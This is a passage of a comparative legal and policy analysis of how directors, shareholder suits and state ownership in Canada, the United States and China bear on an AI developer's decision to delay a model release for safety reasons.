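Suppose Cohere faces the decision in the standard example, with the amounts in Canadian dollars. The three-month delay would cost it C$200 million in revenue but avoid an expected loss of C$60 million, for a net cost of C$140 million.

If the board postpones a product for safety, an unhappy shareholder has two main routes to court. One is a derivative suit, which requires a judge's permission. To get it, the shareholder must notify the directors, act in good faith and persuade the judge that the suit appears to be in the company's interest. The other is the oppression remedy, which protects shareholders, creditors, directors and officers against conduct that unfairly disregards their interests. Under *BCE*, the claimant must show that the company violated a reasonable expectation. An investor would struggle to show that it was reasonable to expect Cohere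 never to postpone a product for safety, especially as the company markets itself on security and has publicly committed to working with a safety institute.

Either claim would probably fail if the board had informed itself and recorded its reasons. A Canadian board can also be more candid in its minutes than a Delaware one. It can write that it gave weight to the people an incident would hurt, because the Supreme Court of Canada allows directors to do so. It should still explain how this serves the corporation, since no Canadian court has held that directors may knowingly give up C$140 million of the company's money purely to benefit strangers.

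If the board releases the model, finding someone with a good claim would be even harder. The release leaves shareholders better off on average, so there would be little to recover in a derivative suit unless the incident happens, and even then the directors can show that the release was expected to benefit the company. Outsiders could sue Cohere for negligence after an incident, but they have no general right to challenge the decision beforehand. The oppression remedy does not protect the public's interests. If Cohere is a federal corporation, the official who administers the Act can also apply to the courts, but only on the same limited grounds.

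The Crown corporation and the government as a whole would have different interests. With a 4.5% stake, the corporation bears C$6.3 million of the C$140 million net cost of delay, so it prefers the release if it considers only its commercial interests. The government as a whole, counting the harm to outsiders, gains about C$234 million from the delay. The cabinet could resolve the disagreement by issuing a directive that requires the corporation to support waiting. But the corporation would have less than a twentieth of the votes, and the decision belongs to Cohere's directors.

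The milestones could make the delay more expensive. Suppose that C$400 million of Ottawa's money depends on a revenue target that the delay makes Cohere miss (the amount and terms are invented). Cohere would lose less than C$400 million, because it would keep the shares it would have issued in return. If the payment came three months late and capital cost Cohere 12% a year, the loss would be about C$12 million. If the government cancelled the payment and Cohere had to sell the shares to someone else at a 10% discount, its existing shareholders would lose about C$44 million. The delay would then cost them C$244 million instead of C$200 million, and the risk above which waiting is worthwhile would rise from 6.7% to 8.1%. The loss would be greater if nobody else wanted the shares and Cohere had to abandon projects.

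The calculation hardly changes for society, because the C$44 million goes to whoever buys the cheaper shares. Waiting still benefits society as a whole at any risk above 1.3%. By setting the revenue target, the government would give the company another reason to release. A clause that moved the target date when Cohere delayed a model for a documented safety reason would remove most of this effect at little cost to the taxpayer. Solomon has declined to disclose some of the contract's terms, including whether it contains such a clause.

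## The United States: Intel, General Motors and the proposed stakes in AI laboratories

Intel's August 2025 deal with the federal government has become the usual model for proposals that the public should own part of the AI laboratories. Intel makes computer chips, not AI models, so it is not a state-backed AI developer.

### What the government got from Intel

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, Intel had won grants payable as it reached construction milestones. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government agreed to release the remaining $5.7 billion of these grants early and to pay another $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares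 at an average price of $20.47, below the market price. Intel's press release described this as a 9.9% stake with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

The government also received a five-year *warrant*, a right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The board can still sell the foundry, but the sale would be very expensive for the other shareholders. Mint, which carried a Wall Street Journal article on the government's portfolio, valued the Intel stake at roughly $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion. That implies a share price of about $95, at which the government would gain about $18 billion by exercising the full warrant. A government could apply the same method to safety, with a warrant that it could exercise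 if a laboratory released a model without agreed tests.

*Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said before the deal that the government would hold non-voting shares. The final agreement instead gave the government voting shares but requires it to vote with the board. It must support the board's nominees and proposals and oppose any that the board does not recommend. It can depart from the board's recommendations only if the law requires it, or on matters that could lead Intel to break the agreement, become unable to honour it, or damage its relationship with the government.

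Intel warned investors in the same filing that this would reduce other shareholders' influence over who sits on the board and what the company does. Opponents of the board must now win about 55.5% of the other shareholders' votes, instead of half, if every share is voted, and about 57% if only three quarters of the other shares are voted. Intel added that the government's presence might deter potential buyers of the company, and a takeover is another way for shareholders to remove a poor board.

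None of the exceptions concerns safety. Suppose a laboratory had a government shareholder on these terms, and other investors proposed that the laboratory publish its safety tests before each release. If the board opposed the proposal, the government would have to vote against it too. Non-voting shares would have kept the government just as passive without giving the board a block of guaranteed votes.

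### The lawsuit over the deal

In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, brought a derivative suit in Delaware against the directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) asks the court to cancel the government's shares. He argues that the directors violated nearly every condition of the business judgment rule. He claims that the contract was unlawful because no statute lets the government take shares in a listed company, and that the directors, who met three times in just over a week, did not inform themselves properly.

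Paisner also claims that Intel's directors had conflicts of interest. On 7 August 2025 Donald Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Tan visited the White House four days later, and Trump said afterwards that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion. Paisner argues that the other directors feared similar attacks, and that the voting agreement benefited them personally because it made them harder to remove. He adds that Intel's law firm had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work.

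These allegations are not equally strong. Paisner says Intel received nothing of value because the government only paid what it already owed. But by his own account, Intel had claimed only $850 million of earned but unpaid grants by the end of June 2025, and most of the rest depended on future milestones. The deal brought that money forward, released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant, and ended the government's right to claw back an earlier $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it. A court could well find that these terms had value to Intel.

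Paisner's argument about legal authority is harder to dismiss, because Intel itself told investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorised or void.

The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits yet. Similar suits are likely elsewhere, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, because the government can be a company's regulator, funder, customer and shareholder at once. Shareholders can then claim that the directors gave away stock to please a regulator. The directors can answer that they needed the government's money or goodwill for the company's long-term plans.

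### Proposals for the laboratories

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly first suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. Trump publicly took up the idea that June. Thubron reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that officials had discussed companies handing over shares voluntarily, with a possible dividend for households.

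On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* puts the value at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. Altman wanted the other leading American developers to give up the same share. A vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents, would hold the stakes. Two people familiar with early conversations provided the information and said the plan might need an act of Congress.

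Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was reportedly not part of the talks, and both Anthropic and the administration later denied discussing a stake in the company. A fund that held shares in every leading laboratory would therefore have needed either Anthropic's agreement or a law.

Support for public stakes crosses party lines. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, wanted to go further than OpenAI's offer. His plan is for a 50% public stake. If those shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block any resolution and, since some shareholders never vote, could usually choose the board. It would also bear half the cost of every safety delay, so it would have less reason than a 5% holder to demand too much caution.

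Trump was vaguer when TIME (2026) interviewed him on 28 September. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he ruled out nationalising the laboratories. Asked why the government had not taken shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

By early December, no such purchase appeared to have followed. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The headline overstates the government's holdings, because Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 15 of the 41 deals as closed, four as partly closed and 22 as only announced. The holdings are mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. The Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon express authority to buy stakes in suppliers of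 minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but not in AI laboratories. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, plan to investigate the existing stakes in 2027.

### An owner that also regulates

The main argument for public stakes is that if AI makes a few companies enormously valuable while many people lose work to it, the public would share in the gain, including people who own no stocks. The government's $8.9 billion investment in Intel shows that such stakes can be profitable. It has more than quadrupled in value, though part of the gain came at the expense of the other shareholders, because Intel issued the shares below the market price.

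The public can also share the gain through taxes. The federal government already taxes companies' profits at 21%, and Congress could raise that rate or tax AI companies separately. But a stake gains value before a company makes any profit, which matters for laboratories that spend more than they earn. It is also harder for a company to avoid than a tax.

Critics object that the state would regulate companies whose profits it shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that a referee with a personal stake in the teams "introduces a whole host of problems". The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what the Pentagon would do if it owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price.

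The state already has an interest in company profits through taxes, so an objection to state shareholdings has to rest on what shares add to that interest. A stake makes the government richer when one particular company beats its rivals, whereas a profits tax applies to every company at the same rate. Officials can also watch the share price every day, and it can fall as soon as investors hear about a delay.

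Two events in June 2026 give some idea of how this might work in practice. Anthropic disabled access to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, to comply with a government export-control directive. Avcioglu (2026) reports that Anthropic was cleared to restore access at the end of the month, after taking steps to resolve officials' safety concerns. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its next model, to a small number of government-approved partners. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI started with a limited preview for such partners. Trump also signed an executive order that month asking developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release.

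The government held no shares in either company, yet it took one laboratory's models off the market and restricted the release of another's. Evidently it did not need a stake to make developers more careful, so the argument for taking one has to be financial.

For directors, the two interventions were legally different. Anthropic's board received a binding order, so whether to obey was not a matter of business judgment, and no shareholder could have sued the board successfully for complying. OpenAI's board received a request it could lawfully have refused, so it remained responsible for the decision, although it would have had good business reasons to agree, given what had happened to its competitor that month.

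The government sent a request to OpenAI, which was discussing a stake, and an order to Anthropic, which was not part of the talks. Differences between the models may fully explain this, and the reports contain no evidence that the talks influenced either decision. But if the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would have had a financial motive to favor OpenAI, and Anthropic's shareholders would have had good reason to doubt the government's explanation.

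Altman's plan for equal stakes would remove much of the government's motive to favour one large laboratory over another. The government would still have an interest in protecting all of them from newcomers and free models, and in keeping the whole industry moving fast.

Companies may also offer shares in the hope of gentler treatment. Engadget describes OpenAI's offer as an attempt to clear political hurdles. The offer became public two days after Anthropic announced that it could restore access to its models. A board that gave away $42.6 billion of stock in the hope of gentler treatment would have to tell its shareholders what they had received in return. If the board wrote down that it expected lighter regulation, that record would be the critics' best evidence.

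A president can influence a company's board even when the government owns no stake, as happened at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, and on 17 November the board said that it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the board had reversed its decision by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors. The White House had no shareholder votes to use against them, but it controls the export licences that Nvidia needs. The promise of passivity in the Intel agreement restrains the government only as a shareholder, which is the weakest of its powers, and does not limit what it can do as a regulator or customer.

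### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* says the accord covers internal controls, outside audits and security measures. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the accord provides for a board committee and that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord.

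The accord is not legally enforceable, so a laboratory that ignored it would face embarrassment rather than a penalty. The accord also lets each laboratory decide whether to release a model. An audit of controls checks only whether a process exists and whether people follow it, so a laboratory could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

Even a promise that nobody can enforce could change directors' duties in practice. A board committee that meets regularly and receives an auditor's reports is the kind of system that Delaware's oversight duty requires, and it protects directors who read the reports and respond to them. It also creates a dated record of every warning, which shareholders can ask to inspect if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing. That record could give them evidence for an enforceable claim, because directors who knew of a danger and did nothing are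 much easier to sue than directors who never heard of it.

The accord would be more useful if the committee had to approve each major release and record its reasons. A court, an auditor or a congressional committee would then at least always have a decision to review.

### General Motors under state ownership

The United States has tried passive ownership before, with a far larger stake. During the financial crisis the government put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker General Motors (GM) and received about 60% of the company when it came out of bankruptcy in July 2009. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having lost roughly $10 billion on the investment.

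The Obama administration described itself as a reluctant shareholder in General Motors and published principles for how it would behave. It would not interfere in daily operations or put government employees on the board, and it would vote only on matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions. At first it intervened more than this. Its officials forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, before the bankruptcy, and the Treasury chose most of the new company's first board, but after that the administration largely followed its principles.

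In February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, the company began to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some GM employees had known of problems with the switch for more than ten years. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that staff had long treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety defect. He also found that nobody told the board about the problem until February 2014.

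Even a more active state owner would probably not have found the defect, because the directors had not heard of it themselves. To intervene usefully, the Treasury would have had to ask in 2009 how reports of deaths and injuries reached the board, and use its votes if the answer was poor. The Treasury's own principles would have allowed this, because the question concerned governance rather than daily management.

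The federal government also regulated GM's cars through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency's staff considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010, and decided against it both times. The first decision came two years before the state owned any shares, so ownership cannot explain it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later blamed poor data and weak analysis at the agency. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle a criminal case in which prosecutors accused it of hiding the defect from the agency from the spring of 2012. The Treasury was a large shareholder for most of that time, but the government did not learn through its shareholding what GM was hiding from the agency.

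The case therefore offers little evidence that a state owner will protect its own company from regulation, at least when the owner stays out of running the company and intends to sell. It also does not show that public ownership improves safety. It is only one case, and an administration that boasted about its paper profits might behave differently from one that wanted to sell its shares.

Shareholders brought a derivative suit against GM's directors over the recall, but the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed it before trial in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2015). Shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must first ask the board to do so, or show that asking would be futile because, for instance, most of the directors face a serious risk of personal liability. To show that risk, GM's shareholders needed to allege facts suggesting bad faith. They acknowledged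 that GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, but argued that it should have been better. The court held that this was not enough, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2016. The directors avoided liability for a failure that killed 124 people, largely because the warnings had never reached them.

### The three-month delay with a 5% government holder

Suppose an American laboratory faces the decision in the standard example, with the amounts in dollars, and the government holds 5% of the laboratory on the same terms as its stake in Intel.

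The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could release the model or wait. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Directors who count outsiders' interests fully will find that waiting is better by $100 million, and they can openly record that reason in the minutes. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so a board that informed itself, had no conflicts and chose to release would very probably be legally safe as well. OpenAI's directors have less freedom, because the company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025 that its directors would consider only its mission on safety questions.

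If the board chose to release, the government could do little as a shareholder. It would have no special right to see the safety team's report and would have to vote with the board at the next meeting. It might be able to sue. Delaware lets shareholders enforce the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A 5% holder qualifies unless it has waived the right. But a court would review the decision months or years later and would probably defer to the board. As a regulator, the government could act before the release, as it did with Mythos and Fable.

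Whether the government would favor the release or the delay depends on whose losses it counts. As an investor, it would bear 5% of the delay's $200 million cost, or $10 million, and avoid $3 million of expected loss, so the release would leave it $7 million better off. If it also counts the $240 million of expected harm to outsiders, the delay is better by $233 million. It would favor the release only if it valued outsiders' losses at less than three cents in the dollar. On these figures, the conflict between its roles as shareholder and regulator looks trivial.

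The share price makes the problem more serious. A 5% stake in a company worth $852 billion is worth $42.6 billion. If investors took the delay as a sign of deeper trouble and the company's value fell by 1%, the government would lose $426 million on paper. Any fall of more than about 0.6% would lose the government more than the delay saves everyone else. A careful official would ignore much of this loss, since the weakness in the model exists whether or not investors know about it. But the paper loss would appear the same day, and the official would have to explain it.

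Keeping the shares in a fund that has no contact with the regulator would reduce the temptation but not remove it. The president would probably appoint the heads of both the fund and the regulator, and Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.

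## China: liability for losing state assets

A manager of a Chinese state company who breaks the rules and loses state money can lose several years of bonuses, be dismissed and be barred from running a state company again. Retirement does not end the liability. A safety delay also loses money, so managers at a state-backed developer have to consider whether they could be punished for waiting. The answer depends on whether the state owns the company or only invests in it.

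### China Telecom and Zhipu

China Telecom is one of the country's three large state telephone companies. The state owns all of its parent group, which holds about 64% of the company listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong. China Telecom's research institute, TeleAI, builds a family of language models called TeleChat. In 2024 it announced that it had trained one with more than 100 billion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

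The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as shareholder for the central government in about a hundred large groups, including China Telecom. Under the Company Law in force since July 2024, SASAC names each group's chair and appoints its directors, except for the employee representative, whom employees elect. For the most important groups, including China Telecom, the Communist Party's central personnel department picks the chair in practice. Shareholders elect the directors of China Telecom's listed company, but the group decides the result because it holds 64% of the votes.

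Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. In 2025, state companies and funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai announced investments in it of well over 2 billion yuan. The founders and their associates are still the largest group of shareholders, and no single public fund controls the company. The state's total share depends on how one counts the funds that mix public and private money.

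Zhipu's shareholders elect its directors. Before a company lists, investors often negotiate a right to name a director or veto certain decisions, but Hong Kong's exchange requires such special rights to end on listing. The public funds therefore have the same rights as any other holder of the same number of shares. Canada or Germany may have obtained stronger rights from Cohere, which is not listed and can still grant special rights by contract.

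The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国企业国有资产法* (2008), the law on state-owned assets in enterprises, counts companies with a minority of state capital as state-invested enterprises. But the Company Law's special chapter on state-invested companies covers only those the state owns or controls. Zhipu arguably falls under the 2008 law, at least for the state's interest in it, but not under that chapter.

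The legislature is revising the 2008 law. A draft from April 2026, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国企业国有资产法(修订草案)* (2026), would add Party leadership to the general principles and create a section on managing minority stakes. If that section gives public funds stricter duties to monitor their investments, they will contact companies like Zhipu more often.

### From the state to the boardroom

At China Telecom, accountability for a major decision runs as follows:

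1. State assets belong to the whole people, and the State Council (China's cabinet) exercises ownership on their behalf.
2. The State Council has SASAC act as shareholder. The 2008 law tells governments to keep this role separate from regulation and not to interfere in a company's lawful business.
3. SASAC appoints the directors, sets performance targets and decides how far the company has met them.
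4. The company's Party committee discusses a major decision before the board does.
5. The board decides, subject to the directors' duties under the Company Law.
6. If the decision loses money, SASAC can investigate the people who made it. The Party's disciplinary bodies and the prosecutors can follow.

The fourth step has no counterpart in the other countries covered so far. Article 170 of the Company Law gives the Party organisation in a state-invested company a leading role, which includes discussing major business matters. Party rules from 2019 require this discussion to take place before the company decides. The matters they list include strategy, large investments, restructuring, and major questions of work safety, social stability and social responsibility. Each company draws up its own list, so a three-month delay to a flagship model might go to the Party committee at one company and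 to a research director at another.

The committee usually considers whether a proposal fits Party policy and national strategy, preserves the value of state assets, and protects the public interest. It can therefore openly take harm to outsiders into account, as the directors of an American public benefit corporation can, but it can give just as much weight to a national campaign to deploy AI quickly.

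The board rarely has reason to overrule the Party committee, because the chair is normally also the Party secretary and several executives sit on both bodies. At China Telecom, the law provides a route for political priorities to reach the directors, which is nearly the reverse of the ordinary rule about nominee directors. A Canadian minister, by comparison, has no lawful way to give orders to Cohere's board. Committee members owe no company-law duties in that role, though most owe them as directors or managers.

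Zhipu has no step in which a Party branch discusses major decisions first. Any Chinese company with at least three Party members may have a Party branch and must give it room for its activities. But the Company Law does not give a branch in a privately controlled company that right of prior discussion.

Directors of both companies owe duties of loyalty and diligence. Diligence is China's version of the duty of care. Directors must act in the company's best interests with the reasonable care of an ordinary manager. Article 20 adds that companies should fully consider employees, consumers and the public interest. It carries no penalty, but it gives a board a better legal basis than most American boards have for delaying a model for the public's sake.

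Article 191 is new and could matter more. Under it, a company must compensate people whom its directors harm in the course of their work, and the directors are also personally liable if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Directors who released a model after reading that it was dangerous might therefore be sued by the victims as well as by shareholders. The courts have had little time to settle what counts as gross negligence under the article.

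### What a loss costs a manager

China has expanded the list of punishable conduct at state companies twice in ten years. In 2016, the State Council introduced lifelong liability for major decisions and listed 54 punishable situations in nine areas, according to Zhejiang Online (2016). SASAC's 2018 rules listed 72 situations in 11 areas, according to China Daily's *China details regulation on central SOEs' asset management*. The current central rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, list 98 situations in 13 areas, according to *New moves to tighten oversight at SOEs* (Ren, 2025).

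Managers are liable for a loss only if they broke a rule or failed to perform a duty properly. The liability rules also cover damage other than financial loss, under the heading "other adverse outcomes".

Provincial regulators have their own versions of the central rules for the companies they own. Yunnan SASAC's *云南省省属企业违规经营投资责任追究实施办法* (2026), which the south-western province adopted in June with reference to the central rules, sets out the procedure and penalties in detail and has lower loss thresholds. The pay deductions below are Yunnan's and apply to a year's performance pay.

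| Class of loss | Central companies | Yunnan's companies | Deduction for those directly in charge | Deduction for the company's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Under 5 million yuan | Under 1 million | Up to 50% | Up to 30% |
| Large | 5 to 50 million | 1 to 10 million | 50–100% | 30–70% |
| Major | 50 million or more | 10 million or more | 100% | 70–100% |

For large and major losses, the manager also forfeits some or all of the incentive pay from the previous three years. Other penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal and a ban from senior posts for five years to life. Managers who have retired or moved elsewhere can lose benefits and may have to pay compensation. Serious cases go to the Party's disciplinary bodies or to prosecutors, since gross dereliction of duty at a state company is a crime if it causes heavy losses.

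The central thresholds are the same as those China Daily reported in 2018, and they are very small for a company of China Telecom's size. The listed company had revenue of about 524 billion yuan in 2024, or about 60 million yuan an hour, so the threshold for a "major" loss is less than one hour's revenue.

Revenue lost to a delay could count as a loss of state assets under Yunnan's rules, even though a delay destroys nothing the company already owns. The rules include indirect losses that can be established and measured, and future losses if there is evidence that they will occur. They also list missed targets among the other adverse consequences. An investigator who wanted to classify a delay as harmful would have little trouble doing so.

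It would be harder to show that the manager broke a rule, but several provisions could support that finding. Failing to perform a duty includes performing it late, and the list of punishable conduct includes poor implementation of Party and government policy. In February 2026, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website reported that SASAC had urged central companies to show more urgency about AI, achieve breakthroughs in large language models and turn research samples into industrial products (CAE 2026). SASAC also asked for reliability, but a manager who had delayed a model for three months would probably give more weight to the call for urgency.

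The same rules also make managers liable if they fail to identify, assess, report and respond to major business risks in time, a duty that resembles Delaware's oversight duty. A weakness that could cost the company 3 billion yuan is surely a major business risk. Directors who never received the safety team's report, or who received it and did nothing, could therefore face an investigation after an incident.

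Yunnan's five provisions on science and technology all concern dishonesty, such as faking progress, inflating research spending and passing off foreign products as domestic ones. None covers releasing a technology that its developer knew was unsafe.

### An exemption with a ceiling

Officials know that managers who fear punishment may avoid useful risks, so the rules exempt some honest failures. Under Yunnan's version, the manager must have acted lawfully, loyally and diligently, made no illegal gain, and caused no major loss or major adverse consequence. The case must also fit one of the listed situations. The relevant ones for a developer are:

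- research that missed its goal because it was experimental or because the technical route changed;
- investment in a new industry that disappointed because of inexperience or unforeseeable outside changes;
- a loss from causes that the manager could not foresee or control, despite having done the job properly;
- a collective decision to which the manager objected or recorded a reservation.

The condition about major losses is the biggest difference from the business judgment rule, which protects honest and informed directors however much money they lose. A Yunnan manager can apply for the exemption after losing 9 million yuan on a sensible experiment, but not after losing 11 million. If SASAC applies the same condition to central companies, its exemption ends at 50 million yuan, which is too low to cover most decisions about a large model.

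The exemption is also partly circular, because a manager who acted lawfully and diligently has usually broken no rule and so has no liability to be exempt from. It matters mainly in doubtful cases, where an investigator might otherwise treat the bad result as evidence that the manager did the job badly.

| | Delaware's business judgment rule | Yunnan's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | A court | The state-asset regulator or the parent company |
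| Starting point | The directors acted properly | The exemption needs official approval |
| Evidence | What the parties put before the court | Interviews, minutes, electronic records, audits and expert opinions |
| Large losses | Protected | Not exempt if "major" |
| Appeal | To a higher court | In writing within a month, with new evidence, usually to the body that made the decision |

In Yunnan, the regulator that owns a state company also investigates its asset losses, decides who caused them, sets the penalties and hears appeals. The managers under investigation can respond to the findings, and the decision has to pass a legal review, but the rules provide no appeal to a court. An investigation should normally take no more than six months after the preliminary checks. Until it ends, the company withholds the managers' unpaid bonuses and generally does not let them resign, so even managers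 who did nothing wrong have good reason to avoid an investigation.

The regulator has an advantage over a court because it can order the company to fix its procedures and can examine a decision without waiting for a shareholder to sue. Long before an incident, it could ask China Telecom how test results reach the board, which nobody did at General Motors.

A manager who cannot get the exemption may still get a lighter penalty. Yunnan allows this for someone who was trying to meet the company's economic, political or social responsibilities without personal gain, or who broke no clear prohibition. A safety delay fits both conditions quite well. Unlike the exemption, this provision has no ceiling on the loss, so it would probably be the better defence for a manager who had delayed a large model.

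### Loss tolerance in government funds

Managers of public venture funds face more lenient rules. In January 2025 the State Council's general office issued guidance on government investment funds, which cities and provinces use to buy shares in companies such as Zhipu. Under the guidance, supervisors should tolerate normal investment risk and judge a fund over its whole life, not simply by the profit or loss on one project or in one year. Some cities go further and accept the total loss of a single early-stage investment.

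This makes sense for venture capital, where most investments disappoint and a few make up for the rest. The State Council has been stricter with other public spending. Caixin's *China Imposes Lifetime Accountability for Officials' Investment Decisions* (2026) reports on April 2026 guidelines that hold officials accountable for life for decisions on government investment projects, partly to curb local debt.

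The fund guidance was written for failed investments rather than safety delays, and it protects the people who run the fund but not the directors of the companies they invest in. If Zhipu postponed a model and its share price fell, the fund's manager could point out that one bad year on one holding is no reason for punishment. Zhipu's directors do not need the guidance, because SASAC's liability rules do not cover them. China Telecom's managers do need protection, but the guidance gives them none when they delay one of the company's own products.

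The guidance may still help Zhipu indirectly. Yunnan's rules punish managers of state companies who buy a minority stake and then fail to use their shareholder rights or to limit losses when circumstances change. A fund manager under similar rules has a motive to press Zhipu for an early release. Loss tolerance weakens that motive, though an official who expects an investigation may still send a stern letter to create a record of having acted.

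### Safety commitments and release checks

Zhipu has made more public safety promises than China Telecom has. At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a framework defining intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The framework was due by February 2025, and Zhipu did not appear to have published one by the end of that year. In December 2024, Zhipu also joined a voluntary pledge by Chinese developers that covers safety teams, testing and transparency.

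China Telecom did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it is subject to SASAC's compliance rules for central companies, the *中央企业合规管理办法*. These rules put the Party committee in charge of compliance, which includes following the company's own articles and internal rules as well as the law.

That definition could protect a cautious manager. Yunnan's liability rules also treat breaking internal rules as a breach. Suppose China Telecom adopted an internal rule that no model may go on sale until it has passed certain safety tests. Releasing a model early would then break the rules, so the company could largely protect its managers from blame for a delay by deciding in advance when they must wait. Zhipu could likewise turn its Seoul promise into an internal rule.

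Both companies must also meet government requirements before offering a model to the public in mainland China. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the cyberspace authorities for services that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. Under the national standard for testing these models, in effect since November 2025, the developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

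These tests mainly check whether a model produces subversive, discriminatory or false content, or reveals private information. They are much less suited to testing whether it could carry out a cyberattack on its own. The measures also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, although these can cause harm too. A model could therefore pass every required test and still have the weakness that worries the developer's safety team.

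A company that postpones a model because it failed the official tests is obeying the law, so nobody can reasonably blame its managers for the lost revenue. They are more exposed to blame if they postpone a model that has passed.

### Fear of harm and fear of loss

Supporters of strict liability argue that it makes managers careful. Lifelong liability suits dangers that take years to appear, because managers remain liable after they change jobs. The Party's integrity rules for state-company leaders, revised in February 2026, also forbid pursuing short-term political achievements that endanger the company, according to ECNS's *China tightens integrity rules for leaders of state-owned enterprises* (2026). Rushing out an unsafe model to impress a ministry would be an example.

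Some evidence suggests that liability does not paralyse managers. In *出资人责任追究的创新驱动效应*, Chen, Jiang and Huang (2025) used the provinces' different adoption dates to study how the rules affected innovation at state companies. They found that companies innovated more efficiently under the rules, and that the effect was stronger where the loss thresholds were lower. They attribute this to better internal controls and less self-serving behaviour by managers. The quality of innovation also improved, including how often other inventors cited the companies' patents.

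The study is evidence against the claim that accountability makes managers too timid to innovate. But it did not measure safety, and its findings do not show how managers would treat a dangerous product. A manager whose company produces better patents may also be more eager to sell its inventions.

The opposing argument is that managers fear what appears in the accounts, which show the cost of a delay but not the accident it prevents. Under the rules, harm to society does count as an adverse consequence, and as a major one if it is felt nationally. But managers are liable for that harm only if they broke a rule, and few rules yet cover the most serious dangers from AI.

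The second argument seems stronger for AI as the rules stand. Fear of blame makes managers follow the rules closely, so it makes them careful about harm only where the rules are about harm. Environmental policy has rules of this kind. In August 2026 the Party and the State Council issued revised rules on officials' liability for environmental damage, reproduced in Xinhuanet's *受权发布丨中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《党政领导干部生态环境损害责任追究办法》* (2026). They impose lifelong liability for serious damage, even if the person has moved, been promoted or retired, and they also serve as the reference for leaders of state companies.

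Under such rules, a factory manager can be punished for polluting a river even if doing so saves money. There are no closely equivalent rules for AI. Party rules from 2017 hold Party committees responsible for cybersecurity, including attacks and large data leaks, but they do not set out when a model is too dangerous to release.

### The three-month delay in China

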